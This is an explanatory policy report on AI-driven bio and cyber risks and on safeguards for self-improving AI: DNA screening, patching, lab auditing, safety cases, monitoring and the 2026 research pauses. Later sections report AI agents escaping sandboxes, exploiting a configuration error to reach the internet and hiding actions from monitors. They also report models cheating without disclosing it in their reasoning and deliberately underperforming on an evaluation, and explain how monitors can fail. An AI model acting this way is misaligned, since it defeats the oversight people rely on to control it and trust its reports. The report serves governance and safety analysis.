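China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because the biggest companies tend to take part in screening. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could reach roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers want American customers. But their estimate is for rules that cover the whole American market, and the November policy covers only part of it.

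Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. They also want 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still get through 28% of the time. It matters that suppliers report suspicious orders, because a buyer who failed could then come to the attention of the police. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers don't screen, because anyone with bad intentions would otherwise order from one of those instead of choosing at random.

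### Limiting an outbreak

Gronvall calls DNA screening only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. Both limit the harm after a pathogen is released and also work against natural outbreaks.

Disease surveillance gives people more time to respond. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from hospital patients. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier lets officials respond when there are about 25 times fewer cases. This requires laboratories to test for unknown pathogens and officials to act on an uncertain warning.

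Protective equipment can be used before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each infected person would infect three others, measures that prevent 70% of those infections reduce the number to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Masks alone are unlikely to achieve that, because many people wear them badly or take them off to eat. They are especially valuable for the people who run hospitals, power stations and waterworks, because losing those workers during a pandemic could cause essential services to fail too.

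Trials, manufacturing and review delay vaccines. Governments can shorten the delay by keeping factories ready, agreeing on trial plans in advance and testing vaccines against families of viruses before an outbreak. This preparation would help less against an engineered virus that differed greatly from those families.

### Finding and fixing software flaws first

In cybersecurity, a company can give defenders a strong model before attackers have one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. With the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The programme later expanded to about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

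Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and often rely on volunteers. The model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Human experts checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May Anthropic had told the projects about roughly 530 serious flaws, and 75 of those had patches.

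Anthropic explains that many of the reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers also had more reports than they could handle and asked it to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. After five months Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, but the security company VulnCheck found that public records showed fewer. Unannounced fixes could explain some of the gap, but outsiders still can't confirm how much the programme has achieved.

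A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose a water utility then needs three months to install the patch. Halving the installation time would shorten the utility's exposure by more than six weeks, compared with one week for halving the time it takes to write the patch. The installation delay is especially risky because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw is.

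### Keeping services running after a break-in

Because some flaws will stay open, utilities should expect attackers to get into their office networks. They can separate their control systems from those networks with firewalls that allow only a few connections, or with one-way gateways, which let readings out but no commands in. The evidence for such barriers is mixed. A password stopped the attacker in Monterrey, but Booz Allen's models often found another route.

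Malware can reach even completely isolated systems. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, apparently entered an isolated plant on a USB drive. AI agents make mistakes in isolating systems more dangerous because they can try every connection quickly, but utilities can use AI to look for the same mistakes first.

Manual operation helps when separation fails. Ukrainian staff restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched some plants to manual operation when ransomware hit it in 2019, refused to pay and restored its data from backups. These are only two cases, and companies that recover badly may be less willing to talk about it. Still, they suggest that a company needs equipment with hand controls, enough people who can use them, and copies of its data that an attacker can't reach. Companies can lose the hand controls and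 the people who can use them as they automate, and may not notice until they run a full exercise.

### Which safeguards can keep pace with AI?

If self-improvement speeds up AI development, safeguards that have to change with each new model will need to change faster. AI can help with some of that work.

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Where AI can speed it up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
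| Classifiers | Getting dangerous help from a closed model | Producing training examples and test attacks | Expert testing |
| Data filtering | Getting dangerous knowledge from a model | Sorting the training data | A new pre-training run |
| DNA screening | Obtaining materials | Improving the software and checking customers | Laws, funding and inspections |
| Disease surveillance | Spread of the disease | Analysing samples | Collecting samples and paying for it |
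| Masks and vaccines | Spread and a failed response | Designing vaccines | Trials and factories |
| Finding and patching flaws | Breaking in | Finding flaws and writing patches | Installing patches |
| Separation and manual operation | Reaching and commanding equipment | Checking network plans | Equipment, staff and practice |

Checking that customers who order synthetic nucleic acids are legitimate could be a cheap first safeguard. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to screening, although it cites a figure of £0.95 per gene-length order for these checks. AI could lower that cost further.

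Laws are much harder to speed up. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025. The policy came 15 months after his deadline and won't take full effect until October 2027, almost two and a half years after the order. NIST's part still depends on funding.

A safeguard that is slow to build can remain useful as attacks change. Masks and manual controls work without having to recognise an attack, although they must be in place when it comes. Classifiers and screening databases need updating to recognise new attacks.

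### Should resilience come before restriction?

Some people would therefore put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, before restricting access to AI models or synthetic DNA. Restrictions on AI models become less effective as open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. They can also hinder honest scientists. Better hospitals and backups help everyone, even if the feared attack never comes, because natural pandemics and faulty software updates will still happen.

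Supporters of restrictions reply that resilience mostly helps after people have started getting hurt. It is also expensive, while classifiers and customer checks are cheap and can work at once. Restrictions can keep the number of attacks down, which matters because a society that can recover from one attack may not cope with five in the same year.

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. Restrictions mainly reduce the first two factors and resilience the third. Halving both the number of successful attacks and the damage from each would leave a quarter of the harm, so restrictions that impose little burden are worth having even when resilience is the priority. In the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, the sponsors describe DNA screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops broader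 protection.

The choice is harder for restrictions with serious drawbacks, such as a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models. A ban would deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools, and other countries might not follow it. Its value depends on how long it delays dangerous abilities. If it delayed them by six months, but vaccine factories and spare grid transformers took three years to build, it would cover only a sixth of the building time. Governments should therefore start building them now, whether or not they restrict open models.

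## Safeguards on self-improvement itself

Vaccine factories and spare transformers take years to build, so it may also make sense to supervise or slow the AI research that makes them urgent. Outsiders could monitor work inside the laboratories, and companies could have to show that a large training run is safe before they start it. Governments could limit how fast AI improves and plan for an emergency. Most of these measures are only proposals, though OpenAI and Anthropic tried parts of them in 2026.

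### Seeing inside the laboratories

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before they sell them, so AI research could speed up a lot before outsiders could tell from any product. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors.

| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could an intelligence explosion happen? | How far chips, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs hold research back; how spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
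| Has one begun? | AI's share of research contributions; how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
| Do people still oversee the research? | How the company decides to use AI more widely; which important decisions rely on it; who checks it; what has gone wrong |

Outsiders need the spending figures to estimate r, the return to research effort, for AI research as companies now do it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index already covers part of the second question, but a company can stop publishing a voluntary figure as soon as it becomes embarrassing. Even if reporting were compulsory, the company would still write its own reports.

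Auditors working inside an AI company could check its safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress, and its first proposal is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. These evaluators would have much the same access as employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

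Some AI companies have already given outside investigators temporary access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, OpenAI planned two days of access, then invited the investigators back twice because the first data had been too limited. A permanent auditor would not need an invitation and could watch how staff handle an ordinary alert. In June, such an auditor might have objected when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop.

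However, an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid conflict. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the regulator that supervises national banks as possible models. Both are government bodies, and a power company can't dismiss its nuclear inspector. Embedded AI auditors would need similar protection from dismissal and a right to take their findings to the government.

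Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules could apply either to companies at the frontier or to every company whose systems pass a set level of research ability. A frontier rule would only ever cover a few companies, while a fixed level would cover more each year as others caught up, which is safer but costs more to enforce.

### Safety cases before large training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why the model is safe to train.

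Suppose a company plans a large run in which agents write and execute code. In its safety case, the company might claim that the agents can't do serious damage outside the data centre. It would argue that they can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they tried, and that staff could shut them down in time. Each argument would need evidence, such as the results of a determined attempt to break out. Reviewers could then challenge the weakest argument, which they couldn't do if the company only said that it takes safety seriously.

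Because the model does not exist yet, the company has to extrapolate from smaller or earlier models, and a dangerous ability might appear partway through training. A good safety case would therefore name points at which training must stop for new tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a step in this direction. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale, studied the model's behaviour and tested its safeguards, though it judged the evidence itself.

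### Monitoring and isolation

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with a low-compute detector that inspects a model's internal activity at every token. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

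A one-hour response time would have been short enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted many hours, but too long at Booz Allen's test factory, where a model reached the control zone in 16 minutes. Monitoring that only raises alerts therefore has to work alongside barriers that slow agents down.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that monitored its agents would therefore get about five-sixths as much work from them as it would without monitoring. That reduction is noticeable but small compared with a doubling in the pace of progress.

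Monitoring works best when a model writes down its reasoning, but this kind of monitoring may be getting less reliable. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as evidence, and OpenAI also warns that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". AISI had already found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Punishing suspicious reasoning in training could make this worse, because a model might learn to cheat without writing down its reasoning.

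Isolating a model does not require knowing what it is thinking. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and has designed its network so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. Chan and colleagues suggest going further for some tests by using air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. These would also make the model's weights harder to steal. But researchers constantly need outside software. OpenAI's agents first got out through the server that supplied it, so an air-gapped laboratory would need a slower way to bring software in, with somebody checking it.

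### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, faster progress need not leave safety further behind. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

AI is well suited to security work because the results are easy to check, such as whether an agent got out of its sandbox. Alignment has no equally clear test. Even when Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers on an alignment problem, people had written the scoring rules. An agent could raise a safety score just by teaching a model to look well behaved. For now, the case for using AI to try many alignment ideas quickly is stronger than the case for replacing the people who can tell whether an idea has worked.

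### The pauses of 2026

Past slowdowns are the best evidence on whether companies can slow down. OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of its research several times.

| Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Varied; many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation, checked one workload at a time |
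| The breach, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Research environments hardened and attacked in tests; wider monitoring |
| The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Flaws patched, internet access barred, monitoring and shutdown systems improved |

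In July OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model built to work on problems for long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways out. Anthropic's own tests had breached three outside organisations. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

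Before ending its September pause in frontier model training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that would take more effort.

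The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had also found weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

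These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop for long. If the best AI gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 of a point. The August changes also failed to prevent the September escape. In each case, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, then decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

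### Limits on pace

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. In the earlier example, where AI gains 60 points a year, a cap of 30 points a year would cut its lead over the defences from 40 points to 20.

Such a cap is hard to write well. The company learns a model's score only after training it, and would have a reason to test it badly. The model might also underperform deliberately, as OpenAI has caught Astra doing in an evaluation. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but automated research is supposed to produce better algorithms, which would allow more capable models within the same limit.

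The cap would also have to cover unreleased models. Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release. That would protect people against misuse but do little about self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The power to halt an experiment raises fewer measurement problems. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. In June, Amodei had argued for new legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his plan, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified outsiders would test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model. He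 compares this to the inspections aircraft must pass. But a model can cause harm before release, which an aircraft rarely does. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Plans for an emergency

Governments also need to know what they would do if a company lost control of its agents. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, and war games to practise them. A useful plan would name the official who can order a data centre to disconnect, list the cloud companies to call, and explain how to search for keys or copies that the agents had left elsewhere. Working out these steps during a crisis would take time. OpenAI needed nine days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face breach, even though only two companies had to communicate at that point.

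Preparation requires little sacrifice compared with slowing AI, and it is useful even if no intelligence explosion happens, so it is the easiest of these measures to defend. However, a plan for disconnecting data centres does not help once AI agents can run elsewhere.

### What binds anyone now

Companies' own policies come closest to a promise to stop. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, and under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

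The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court.

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have gone further with transparency measures, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how companies can comply. None of these laws limits how fast AI systems may improve themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It applies mainly to models released to customers and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from systems that get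 round oversight. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not cover internal AI research adequately or do not say which indicators to report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and proposes principles for legislation. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei means these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. thezvi considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate".

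Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026. It calls for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Neither the United States nor China had signed it when it was published.

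The United States and China are talking to each other instead. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would hold a dialogue by November. It would include sharing ways to test models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global AI regulation, according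 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An alert channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it does not slow AI development.

### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how to build AI safely, but need time to do so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody knows how much safety research would achieve in that time. But the events of 2026 support his basic point, since companies were still finding holes in their defences while building more capable agents that those defences would have to contain.

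Trump objects that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei also wants to keep China from overtaking, by restricting its access to chips and preventing the theft of models. But the leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability when AISI tested them, so the United States could not slow down by a year or two on its own and be sure of keeping its lead. One reply is that followers learn partly by copying the leader, so they would slow down too, though probably by less.

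Chip restrictions would make a one-sided slowdown safer, but they also make a joint one harder to negotiate. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and that China threatened countermeasures. Alberto quotes the newspaper as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

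A joint slowdown would need verification, which sceptics doubt is possible. A data centre that is improving an AI system looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, so inspecting it is harder than counting missiles. Supporters reply that frontier research needs huge, power-hungry sites that are hard to hide, and that embedded auditors could see what the chips are doing. These checks would work better for new data centres than for software research on chips a company already owns, which is where Chan and colleagues expect the fastest feedback. They want governments to fund research on verification now. Until that research succeeds, an agreement would depend partly on trust.

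Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. This objection is personal for Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models if frontier development slowed, and Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes and computing power to direct AI towards neglected diseases. These would recover only some of the lost benefit. Someone could reasonably accept slower medical progress to reduce a 10% chance of catastrophe, but refuse it if they put the chance at 0.1%.

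The last objection concerns who would decide when to slow AI research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Limits agreed among today's leaders could also keep newcomers out. Chan and colleagues warn that if a government held the power instead, officials could slow every company except a favoured one. Published criteria, independent auditors and a right of appeal would reduce that risk. If AI research is left alone, however, an intelligence explosion could give whoever controlled it more power than any regulator would have.
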